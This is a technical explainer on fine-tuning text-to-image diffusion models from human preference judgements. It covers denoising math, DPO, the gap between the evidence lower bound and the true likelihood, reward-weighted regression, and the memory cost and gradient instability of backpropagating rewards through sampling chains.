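# Fine-tuning diffusion models from human preferences without backpropagating through the full denoising chain

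## Diffusion models, human preferences and the fine-tuning problem

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many steps. Stable Diffusion and Imagen, which turn written prompts into images, are well-known examples. Developers first train such a model on a large collection of captioned images, which teaches it what images with a given caption tend to look like. This training goal differs slightly from what users want. Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, list the usual complaints: wrong object counts and colours, blurry images or visible artefacts, and unrequested violent or explicit content.

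Fine-tuning from human preferences is a second round of training that uses people's judgements of finished images to correct such faults. It is an established part of building image generators. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 applied one such method to their large base models. This kind of training is awkward because a model takes tens of steps to make an image and people judge it only once, at the end.

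### Adding noise and learning to remove it

Most later work builds on the recipe that Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out. It begins by ruining good images. Take a training image $x_0$ and mix in a little Gaussian noise at each of $T$ steps:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,z_t, \qquad z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Each $\alpha_t$ is a number slightly below 1 that the designer chooses in advance. Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$ and increased the added variance $1-\alpha_t$ from 0.0001 to 0.02. With these values, the original image has a weight of about 0.006 in $x_T$, so $x_T$ is effectively pure noise.

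A sum of Gaussian noises is itself Gaussian, which gives a shortcut from the clean image to any noise level in one jump:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = \alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t, \quad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The network $\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)$ receives the noisy image, the step number and the prompt $c$, and outputs an estimate of $\epsilon$. Its target is all the noise that separates $x_t$ from the clean image, as *Generative Models* (2026) stresses, and not only the increment from the latest step. The training loss is the squared error of that estimate:

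$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0, c, t, \epsilon}\,\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2.$$

Each pre-training update samples an image with its caption, a random step $t$, and some noise, forms $x_t$ in one jump, runs the network once, and adjusts the weights. The model learns the denoising steps one at a time, so pre-training never runs the whole chain, even though generating an image takes many steps. Much of the work on preference fine-tuning tries to recover that convenience.

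The loss tracks probability less closely than its derivation suggests. Ho and colleagues started from a bound on the log-probability of the training images, then dropped the weights on the terms for different $t$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, the unweighted version cut the Fréchet inception distance (a gap between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better) from 13.51 to 3.17, but made the bound on the log-probability slightly worse. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise describes the objective as conventionally derived from likelihood but typically departing from it in practice.

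### Drawing an image step by step

Generation runs in the opposite direction. The sampler draws $x_T$ from a standard Gaussian and then, for each $t$ from $T$ down to 1, draws a slightly cleaner image from

$$p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = \mathcal{N}\big(x_{t-1};\ \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c),\ \sigma_t^2 I\big),$$

$$\mu_\theta(x_t, t, c) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\right).$$

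In words: subtract a share of the predicted noise, rescale, and add a small dose of fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma_t$. Only the mean depends on the network. The variance is a constant, and Ho and colleagues found that two quite different choices for it worked about equally well. It need not be constant. Nichol and Dhariwal (2021), in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, had the network learn the variance too, and could then sample with about a tenth of the network calls at almost no loss of quality. Still, the fixed-variance step is the one to keep in mind here, because it makes the probability of a single step very easy to write down:

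$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c) = -\frac{\|x_{t-1} - \mu_\theta(x_t, t, c)\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2} + \text{constant}.$$

One network call is enough to compute the log-probability of a denoising step from the saved noisy images before and after it, up to a constant that does not depend on the weights. The probability of the finished image is harder to compute because many different denoising paths could have led to it.

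Fresh noise at every step is optional. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that one trained network supports a whole family of samplers. Each of them first uses the predicted noise to guess the clean image,

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}},$$

and then puts most of the noise back:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) + \sigma_t z.$$

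One setting of $\sigma_t$ recovers the sampler of Ho and colleagues. Setting $\sigma_t = 0$ gives a deterministic sampler, in which the starting noise and the prompt determine the image. The same construction lets a sampler visit only some of the noise levels, which Song and colleagues used to make good images 10 to 50 times faster. The number of sampling steps can therefore be much smaller than the number of noise levels. *RL for Consistency Models* (2024) gives 1000 as the usual number of noise levels, but about 50 or more as the usual number of steps in reinforcement learning on diffusion models. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) puts the usual number of noisy images on a path at 20 to 50.

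Fine-tuning with the log-probability formula above requires noisy sampling ($\sigma_t > 0$), which gives each step a range of possible outcomes that training can make more or less likely. With deterministic sampling ($\sigma_t = 0$), each step has only one possible outcome, and the formula divides by zero.

### Latents, guidance and LoRA

Three components appear in nearly every experiment. The first is the latent. Denoising full-resolution pixels takes a lot of computation. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) cite training times of 150 to 1,000 days on a single V100 graphics processor for the strongest pixel-based models of the time. They trained an encoder to compress an image into a smaller array, ran the diffusion process on that array, and used a decoder to convert the result to pixels in a single pass. The prompt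 enters their network through cross-attention layers, which let each part of the image draw on the words. The algebra is the same in a model of this kind, but every $x_t$ is a latent, including $x_0$, which the decoder converts into the picture that people see.

Classifier-free guidance makes images follow the prompt more closely. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, dropped the conditioning information at random during training, so that one network learned to predict noise both with it and without it. At sampling time they exaggerated the difference:

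$$\tilde\epsilon = (1+g)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c) - g\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, \varnothing),$$

where $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt and $g$ sets the strength. A larger $g$ tends to buy better individual images at the price of variety, and each step now needs two network evaluations. Guidance also shifts the mean of every denoising step. If people judged guided images and the fine-tuning code computes step probabilities without guidance, the code is training a somewhat different sampler from the one they judged.

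Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the memory needed for fine-tuning. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) kept each original weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and trained only a correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$. On the language model GPT-3, this cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, mostly because the optimiser no longer stores anything for the frozen weights. LoRA suits preference training well because $B$ starts at zero, which makes the fine-tuned model initially an exact copy of the original, and because removing $BA$ at any time restores the original.

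Notation differs between papers. Here $x_T$ is pure noise, $x_0$ is the finished image, and where a sampler skips noise levels, $x_{t-1}$ means the next one it visits. Song and colleagues write $\alpha_t$ for what Ho and colleagues call $\bar\alpha_t$. Ho and Salimans number their sampling steps upwards from the noise. Yang and colleagues keep the diffusion numbering for images but number decisions in the opposite direction, so their decision 0 starts from $x_T$.

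### From human choices to a reward

Human judgement usually enters training as a comparison. A labeller sees two images for the same prompt $c$ and picks one. The result is a preference pair, with a winner $x_0^w$ and a loser $x_0^l$. To turn many such choices into something a model can optimise, researchers need an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every image a hidden score $r(c, x_0)$, the reward, and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

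$$P(x_0^w \succ x_0^l \mid c) = \frac{e^{r(c, x_0^w)}}{e^{r(c, x_0^w)} + e^{r(c, x_0^l)}} = \sigma\big(r(c, x_0^w) - r(c, x_0^l)\big).$$

Here $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ is the logistic function, unrelated to the noise level $\sigma_t$. A reward gap of 1 means that people pick the better image about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means they pick it about 88% of the time. Adding a constant to the rewards of all images for a given prompt doesn't change these probabilities. The model simplifies preferences by giving each image a single score, so two groups of people with consistent but opposite tastes look like one group that chooses at random.

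One way forward is to train a separate network, a reward model $r_\phi$, to predict the scores. Its loss is the negative log-probability of the choices that people made:

$$L(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(c, x_0^w) - r_\phi(c, x_0^l)\big).$$

ImageReward, which its developers trained on human ratings of images for given prompts, is a widely used example. A reward model can score any number of new images without further labelling, and the generator can then train against the scores. Maximising them outright is risky, because the reward model is reliable only on images like those it has seen. The usual objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the original generator, the reference model $p_{\text{ref}}$:

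$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{c,\; x_0 \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[r(c, x_0)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_c\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\big).$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the generator where the reward model is accurate and also discourages it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring outputs.

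### Direct preference optimization

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found that the separate reward model is unnecessary. They worked with language models and used $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for the answer, but the argument below uses the image notation. The argument treats the model as producing its output in a single step, with a computable probability $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$.

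Fix a prompt and ask which distribution maximises the objective above. Define

$$p^*(x_0 \mid c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\,p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)\,e^{r(c, x_0)/\beta},$$

where $Z(c)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p^*) + \beta\log Z(c)$. The second term does not depend on $\theta$ and the first is largest when $p_\theta = p^*$, so $p^*$ is the best possible generator. It is the reference model with each output reweighted by its exponentiated reward.

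Nobody can use that formula directly, since computing $Z(c)$ means adding up over every possible image. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the generator:

$$r(c, x_0) = \beta\log\frac{p^*(x_0 \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)} + \beta\log Z(c).$$

Now put this into the Bradley–Terry formula, which contains only the difference between two rewards. Both images answer the same prompt, so both rewards carry the same $\beta\log Z(c)$, and it cancels. Had the two images come from different prompts, it would have stayed. Replacing the unknown $p^*$ with the trainable $p_\theta$ leaves the DPO loss:

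$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0^w \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0^w \mid c)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0^l \mid c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_0^l \mid c)}\right).$$

At the start of training the two models are identical, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$. Each update raises the probability of the winner and lowers that of the loser. The update is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks badly, so pairs that it already ranks correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing. Rafailov and colleagues report that language models can degenerate without this weighting. With it, DPO matched or beat reinforcement learning on summarisation and single-turn dialogue, on models of up to 6 billion parameters. According to Liu and colleagues, DPO's weaknesses include a tendency to overfit the fixed set of pairs and sensitivity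 to settings such as $\beta$.

### One judgement, many steps

The probabilities in the DPO loss can be computed exactly for a language model, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For a diffusion model, the corresponding quantity $p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$ has no usable closed form.

The preference label is also a poor match for the way the model works. It records one binary choice between two finished images, but the same weights $\theta$ acted at each of the 20 to 50 denoising steps behind each image, and the label doesn't show which steps made the difference. Lamba and colleagues point out that a fault in the image may have arisen early or late in denoising. Asking people to judge the intermediate images would hardly help. Yang and colleagues observe that the early ones are so close to pure noise that even an expert would struggle to rate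 them. The direct approach, which computes a gradient at the finished image and carries it back through every denoising step, takes a great deal of memory.

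## Why the probability of a finished image is hard to compute

A sampler that adds noise at every step can arrive at the same image along many denoising paths, and the probability of the image is the total over all of them. The probability of any single path is simple. Write $x_{0:T}$ for the whole path, from pure noise $x_T$ to the finished image $x_0$. Its probability is that of the starting noise times that of each step:

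$$p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c) = p(x_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t, c).$$

Every factor is a Gaussian. (Images are continuous, so strictly speaking these are probability densities.) To get the probability of the image alone, integrate over everything that came before it:

$$p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \int p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\; dx_1\, dx_2 \cdots dx_T.$$

Each mean contains the output of a large nonlinear network, so after one step the distribution no longer has any standard form. If each mean were a fixed multiple of $x_t$, the steps would be linear, the distribution would stay Gaussian, and the probability would be easy to compute. Numerical integration is infeasible at this size, because a Stable Diffusion 1.5 latent has 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers and a 50-step path leaves 819,200 variables to integrate over. Random sampling is also impractical. Running the sampler many times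 as far as $x_1$ and averaging $p_\theta(x_0 \mid x_1, c)$ gives the right answer on average, but practically every run would produce a different image and contribute almost nothing.

### A two-step example

Suppose an "image" is a single number. Start from $x_2 \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$, multiply by 0.8, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.6, and do the same again:

$$x_1 = 0.8\,x_2 + 0.6\,z_1, \qquad x_0 = 0.8\,x_1 + 0.6\,z_0.$$

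After one step the variance is $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$, so $x_1$ again follows $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, and so does $x_0$. The density at the finished value $x_0 = 1$ is therefore 0.242.

One path that ends at $x_0 = 1$ is $x_2 = 1$, $x_1 = 0.5$, $x_0 = 1$. The starting value has density 0.242. The first step has mean 0.8, so $x_1 = 0.5$ has density 0.587. The last step has mean 0.4, so $x_0 = 1$ has density 0.403. The path's density is the product of these three, 0.057. Another path to the same end, $x_2 = -1$, $x_1 = 0$, $x_0 = 1$, has density 0.011. These path densities are over three numbers, so they are not fractions of the density of $x_0 = 1$ alone, but integrating them over all values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ gives that density, 0.242.

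Next, replace $0.8x$ with $\tanh(5x)$, a function that pushes most inputs close to −1 or +1. The density of the first path is as easy to compute as before and comes to 0.076. The density of $x_1$ is now

$$p(x_1) = \int \mathcal{N}(x_2;\, 0,\, 1)\;\mathcal{N}\big(x_1;\, \tanh(5x_2),\, 0.36\big)\, dx_2.$$

In the linear version, the exponent was quadratic in $x_2$, so we could solve the integral by completing the square. That no longer works with a squared $\tanh$ in the exponent. The result has two humps and no simple formula, and the next step has to start from it. A computer can still do the sums on a grid when each step has one number, but not when each step has 16,384.

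### The evidence lower bound

The most common substitute exploits the fact that plausible paths to a known image are easy to find: add noise to the image. Let $q(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)$ be the density of a path that the noising process produces. Then

$$\log p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \log \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{q(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)}{q(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)}\right] = \text{ELBO}_\theta(x_0, c).$$

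The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), and the shortfall is

$$D_\theta(x_0, c) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x_{1:T} \mid x_0)\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{1:T} \mid x_0, c)\big).$$

This gap measures how much the paths that noising produces differ from the paths the generator would have taken to reach the image. Other models that use such a bound can tighten it by improving $q$ during training. A diffusion model keeps $q$ fixed, as *Generative Models* explains, so only a change in the generator can shrink the gap.

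In the linear example, there is no gap between the ELBO and the true log-density. The noising process also multiplies by 0.8 and adds noise of 0.6, and the first of the paths above has a density of 0.2366 under it. Dividing the path's density under the model, 0.0573, by 0.2366 gives 0.242, the true density at $x_0 = 1$. Every other path to $x_0 = 1$ gives the same ratio. A gap appears if fine-tuning changes the factor in the last denoising step from 0.8 to 1 while the noising process stays the same. At $x_0 = 1$, the true log-density then falls by 0.021 and the ELBO by 0.056. At $x_0 = 1.15$, the log-density rises by 0.021 but the ELBO falls by 0.015.

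The attraction of the ELBO is its price. With fixed step variances it reduces to the familiar denoising errors,

$$\text{ELBO}_\theta(x_0, c) = \text{constant} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\big\|^2, \qquad w_t = \frac{(1-\alpha_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2\,\alpha_t(1-\bar\alpha_t)},$$

so one random $t$, one draw of noise and one forward and backward pass give an unbiased estimate of its gradient. The estimate can be very noisy, though. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, used the weights that make the loss a true bound and measured a loss variance of 98.48 on CIFAR-10. Drawing the heavily weighted noise levels more often cut it to 0.068.

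No amount of sampling removes the gap between the bound and the true value. Song, Murray and colleagues give a rough idea of its size. For one CIFAR-10 model, the encoding length was 3.28 bits per colour value using the bound, against 3.16 using the deterministic method described below. The comparison is only approximate because the two numbers are for slightly different samplers. Still, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a difference of 0.12 bits per value adds up to about 370 bits, or a factor of about $2^{370}$ in probability.

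A gap of that size would do no harm if it cancelled, since preference losses and policy gradients use ratios between two models. For the current model and an older copy of it,

$$\frac{e^{\text{ELBO}_\theta}}{e^{\text{ELBO}_{\text{old}}}} = \frac{p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_0 \mid c)}\;e^{D_{\text{old}} - D_\theta}.$$

*GenPO++* (Hu, Ding et al., 2026), a paper on robot control, points out that the two gaps need not be equal, so the ratio is biased whenever an update changes the gap. Exponentiating a noisy estimate adds more bias, even if the estimate is right on average.

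### The likelihood of a deterministic sampler

Without added noise, only one path leads to each image and there is nothing to add up. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, showed that every noisy diffusion process has a deterministic twin with the same distribution of images at each noise level. In continuous time the twin follows an equation $dx_t/dt = v_\theta(x_t, t, c)$, with a velocity $v_\theta$ computed from the predicted noise. To score an image, run the equation from $x_0$ back to its starting noise $x_T$ and keep track of how much the flow squeezes or stretches the space around the path:

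$$\log p^{\text{ODE}}_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \log p(x_T) + \int_0^T \mathrm{tr}\!\left(\frac{\partial v_\theta(x_t, t, c)}{\partial x_t}\right) dt.$$

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries of a matrix with one row and one column per number in the latent. Computing all of them would take thousands of derivative passes at every step. The usual shortcut, the Skilling–Hutchinson estimator, draws a random vector $u$ with mean zero and identity covariance and computes $u^\top J u$, since $\mathbb{E}[u^\top J u] = \mathrm{tr}(J)$ for any square matrix $J$. Each draw takes one derivative pass and gives an estimate that is correct on average.

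Apart from solver error and the noise in the trace, the result is exact for the deterministic sampler, but not necessarily for the noisy one. Song, Murray and colleagues prove that the two samplers share one distribution if the network's output matches the true gradient of the log-density of some diffusion process at every noise level. A trained network won't quite match it. *Maximum Likelihood Training for Score-Based Diffusion ODEs by High-Order Denoising Score Matching* (2022) adds that, without an exact match, a low denoising loss guarantees nothing about the deterministic sampler's likelihood.

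The larger obstacle is the amount of computation. The solver that Song, Murray and colleagues used needed around 550 network evaluations on CIFAR-10 and 450 on ImageNet, with images only 32 pixels wide. The likelihood is useful for measuring a model but much less useful for training one, because every optimisation step would need a new solve. The gradient would also have to pass through the whole solve, including a trace that already contains a derivative, and this is the kind of computation that preference fine-tuning is meant to avoid.

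One way to get rid of the trace is to redesign the sampler. Hu, Ding and colleagues build each new state from the two before it,

$$x_{i+1} = (1-s)\,x_i + s\,x_{i-1} + (1+s)\,\Delta t\,v_\theta(x_i, t_i),$$

where $s$ is a fixed number and $i$ counts steps in the direction of generation. The pair $(x_{i+1}, x_i)$ contains the input that the network saw, so it is possible to recover $x_{i-1}$ exactly, and the stretching factor depends only on $s$. This yields exact likelihood ratios for the pair of states, with no trace to estimate. Inverting the sampler still takes a network call at every step, one after another, and the experiments are on robots, whose actions have far fewer dimensions than images.

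### The probability of the recorded path

The remaining option is to save the noisy images during sampling and use the probability of the path the model took. This probability can be computed exactly if the sampler adds noise. Its logarithm is a sum over steps, and the saved images are fixed data, so the gradient of each term needs only one forward and backward pass. A full path requires $T$ such passes, but they can run one at a time, using only the memory of a single step.

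It becomes an approximation when someone reads it as the probability of the image. In the linear example, take the gradient with respect to the factor in the last step. For the path through 0.5 it is 0.83, which suggests that a larger factor makes $x_0 = 1$ more likely. For the path through 0 it is zero. The true gradient of $\log p(x_0)$ at $x_0 = 1$ is also zero, and averaging the path gradients over all paths that end at 1, in proportion to their densities, gives exactly that. This holds in general, for nonlinear networks too:

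$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_0 \mid c) = \mathbb{E}_{x_{1:T} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_0, c)}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{0:T} \mid c)\big].$$

The gradient from one recorded path is noisy but unbiased, as long as the current model sampled the path. Policy gradient methods rely on this. A preference dataset that contains only finished images has no recorded paths, which is a large part of the ELBO's appeal. *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* (Wang, Ermon and colleagues, 2026) describes how preference losses can replace DPO's log-ratios with differences in denoising error.

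### Reward-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression is the plainest case of a method that treats the bound as if it were the likelihood. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* defines it as a loop. The current model generates images for a set of prompts, a reward function scores them, and the ordinary denoising loss trains the model on those same images, with weights

$$w(x_0, c) = \frac{1}{Z}\,e^{r(c, x_0)/\beta}.$$

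Then the next round begins. A simpler variant keeps the images whose reward exceeds a threshold and discards the rest.

The justification comes from the derivation of DPO, where the same weights turn the reference model into the optimal generator $p^*$. Maximising the weighted average of $\log p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$ over the reference model's images would therefore fit the model to $p^*$. But the loop uses the denoising loss in place of $\log p_\theta(x_0 \mid c)$. This loss comes from a bound on that quantity, usually with the bound's weights $w_t$ dropped. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* argues that the procedure therefore has no theoretical justification and optimises the expected reward only very approximately. The paper's policy gradient method uses exact step probabilities, and it did better in the experiments.

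The objection is correct, though perhaps a little too strong. All the weights are positive, so each round is ordinary diffusion training on a reweighted set of images, and ordinary diffusion training works well despite the same gap. The substitution is riskier in methods that also push the model away from bad images.

### How the choice of estimate affects training

*DiPOD* (Jiang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) explains that a method that lowers the ELBO to make a bad image less likely may not lower the image's probability at all. It can instead widen the gap between the ELBO and the log-probability by making the network a worse denoiser. Once the gap is large, its gradient also distorts every later update. This hardly matters at the start of fine-tuning. If a well-trained model has a gap near zero, the gap is near its minimum, so its gradient is also near zero and the ELBO's gradient points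 in the right direction.

Jiang and colleagues measured the gap between the ELBO and the true log-likelihood in a toy diffusion model that writes two letters, each A or B. The model has only four possible outputs, so they could compute the true probabilities. The gap grew substantially during training with a policy gradient that used the ELBO as the log-likelihood. To counter this, they added a term that raises the ELBO on the model's own samples, both good and bad. On an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, this raised accuracy from 12.5% to 75.4% on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, but only from 81.5% to 83.2% on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. Results varied considerably with the random seed. *GDSD* (2026), which also studies diffusion language models, likewise reports that the ELBO's bias can make training collapse.

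Evidence from images is more favourable to the ELBO. Choi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design Space of Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, a flow-matching model, and varied the loss, the likelihood estimate and the sampler. The main reward was GenEval, a test of whether the image contains the requested objects in the right numbers, colours and positions. The final scores were close:

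| Loss | Likelihood estimate | Sampler | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | Recorded path | Noisy | 0.92 |
| Plain policy gradient | Recorded path | Noisy, with guidance | 0.95 |
| Plain policy gradient | ELBO | Noisy | 0.90 |
| Plain policy gradient | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 |
| Policy gradient with a penalty on large updates | ELBO | Noisy | 0.96 |
| Policy gradient with a penalty on large updates | ELBO | Deterministic | 0.96 |

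Training time differed much more. With deterministic sampling, the ELBO reached a score of 0.95 about 4.7 times faster than Flow-GRPO, an earlier method that uses path probabilities. With noisy sampling, it was only 1.24 times faster. Choi, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the likelihood estimate is the dominant factor, but most of the speedup seems to come from the sampler, since deterministic sampling needed about 10 steps per image and noisy sampling about 40. The ELBO contributes by making deterministic sampling usable, because path probabilities don't exist without noise.

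The experiment also does not show that a more accurate likelihood estimate improves training. Choi, Zhu and colleagues tried three sets of weights for the denoising errors. Training was stable except with the weights that come from deriving the bound. Equal weights and weights that rescale each error by its own size both worked well, although neither gives a true bound on the log-probability. Estimating the weighted error from a single noise level worked about as well as using all of them.

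Six months later, several of the same researchers dropped the likelihood altogether. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models via Velocity Matching*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that estimating likelihood ratios with the ELBO introduces bias and high variance. They instead weight the model's ordinary training loss directly by the reward, with negative weights for poor images and an extra term that keeps the model near a reference. Their method matched or beat the path-based methods they tested on images and video. It is still closely related to the ELBO-based update, which reduces to the same reward-weighted loss when the images come from the current model, because the ratio then equals 1.

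## What it costs to backpropagate through the sampling chain

When a neural network computes the reward, we can take the reward's gradient, which measures how a small change to each pixel would change the reward. Backpropagation can carry that gradient through every denoising step to the generator's weights, without computing a likelihood.

Write one deterministic step as $x_{t-1} = f_t(x_t, \theta)$, leaving out the prompt. The same weights act at every step, and a change to $x_{t-1}$ alters everything after it, so the chain rule gives a sum of products:

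$$\frac{d\,r(x_0)}{d\theta} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial r}{\partial x_0}\, J_1 J_2 \cdots J_{t-1}\, \frac{\partial f_t}{\partial \theta}, \qquad J_s = \frac{\partial x_{s-1}}{\partial x_s}.$$

For a Stable Diffusion latent with 16,384 numbers, each matrix $J_s$ has about 268 million entries. Software avoids building these matrices by starting from $a_0 = \partial r/\partial x_0$ and repeating $a_t = a_{t-1}J_t$, which takes one backward pass through the network per step. That pass also gives the step's contribution to the weight gradient. The procedure changes little for a noisy sampler, because the noise drawn at each step is treated as a constant.

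Each backward pass needs the activations from the matching forward pass. Sampling runs from step $T$ down to step 1 and the gradient travels the other way, so the activations from the start of sampling are used last. All $T$ sets must therefore still be in memory when the reward model scores the image. This is backpropagation through time, the standard way to train recurrent networks, with the denoising network as the repeated unit. Watson, Chan and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem early, in *Learning Fast Samplers for Diffusion Models by Differentiating Through Sample Quality*. They backpropagated through the chain to tune a sampler's settings, not the network's weights, and noted that memory grows linearly with the number of steps.

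### The arithmetic for Stable Diffusion

*Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (Prabhudesai, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes AlignProp, a method that backpropagates a reward through 50 steps of Stable Diffusion. Ordinary training with one image at a time takes about 20 GB of GPU memory, so the paper estimates that backpropagating through 50 steps would take about 1 TB. LoRA, which trains 800,000 parameters instead of 800 million, halves that to about 500 GB by the paper's estimate. Gradient checkpointing then reduces it to 15 GB, which fits on a single GPU.

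The two large figures are probably too high. Neither can be a measurement, because the four A100 GPUs that Prabhudesai and colleagues used hold at most 320 GB in total. Multiplying 20 GB by 50 counts the weights, their gradients and the optimiser's stored averages 50 times, although all the steps share one copy. In 32-bit precision, 800 million parameters take 3.2 GB. Their gradients, plus the two averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for each parameter, take another 9.6 GB. That leaves about 7 GB of the 20 for activations. Multiplying only the activations by 50 and adding the shared memory gives a total of roughly 370 GB, which is still far too much for one GPU. LoRA also saves most of the 9.6 GB only once.

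Checkpointing saves so much memory because the latents are tiny compared with the activations. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) used it for a similar method, DRaFT, in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. They saved only the input latent of each step. During the backward pass, they reran the network on each latent to recreate that step's activations, then discarded them before moving to the next. Fifty Stable Diffusion latents take about 3 MB in 32-bit precision, so peak activation memory is little more than that of a single step.

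Checkpointing saves memory but requires more computation. One update takes 50 network calls to sample the image, 50 more to recreate the activations, and 50 backward passes, compared with one forward and one backward pass in pre-training. Prabhudesai and colleagues say their memory savings double the processing per training step. They also tried EDICT, an invertible sampler that can recover earlier latents from later ones, but it ran at half the speed of checkpointing and reached a lower reward.

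### Exploding gradients

Checkpointing doesn't change the gradient, and the full gradient is hard to use because the earliest step's term contains a product of 49 matrices. If each matrix stretched the gradient by 10%, the product would make it about 107 times as large. If each shrank it by 10%, about 0.6% would be left.

Clark and colleagues found that the gradient grows sharply as it passes through more sampling steps. Clipping, which scales down any gradient longer than a set limit, helped somewhat. With the full chain, a limit of 0.001 worked much better than a limit of 1,000, whereas with a single step the limit made almost no difference. But clipping doesn't change the gradient's direction. The gradient through the last step alone was nearly at right angles to the gradient through more than 30 steps, so the two would update the model quite differently.

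Following the full gradient works badly, even though the gradient is exact, because it describes only an infinitesimal change to the weights and real updates are finite. If the reward's slope changes sharply as the weights change, the gradient at one point predicts little about the effect of a whole update. In an extreme case, Prabhudesai and colleagues found that with full backpropagation, the model produced the same image for every prompt within two epochs.

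### Where to stop the gradient

The usual remedy is to treat one of the latents, $x_K$, as a constant. The sum then keeps only the terms for the last $K$ steps, and the matrix products become short. Several well-known methods differ mainly in where they make this cut:

| Method | Image that the reward model scores | Steps that carry the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| ReFL | Estimate of the clean image from a random late step | That step only |
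| DRaFT | Finished image | All 50 |
| DRaFT-K | Finished image | The last $K$ |
| DRaFT-LV | Finished image and re-noised copies of it | The last one, with several draws of noise |
| AlignProp | Finished image | The last $K$, with $K$ drawn at random from 0 to 50 for each update |

ImageReward introduced ReFL, which stops sampling early, estimates the finished image $\hat{x}_0$ in one step, and backpropagates through only that step. This saves the remaining sampling steps, but when a lot of noise is left, the estimate can be blurry, unlike the finished images that reward models are trained on. DRaFT, by contrast, always scores the finished image.

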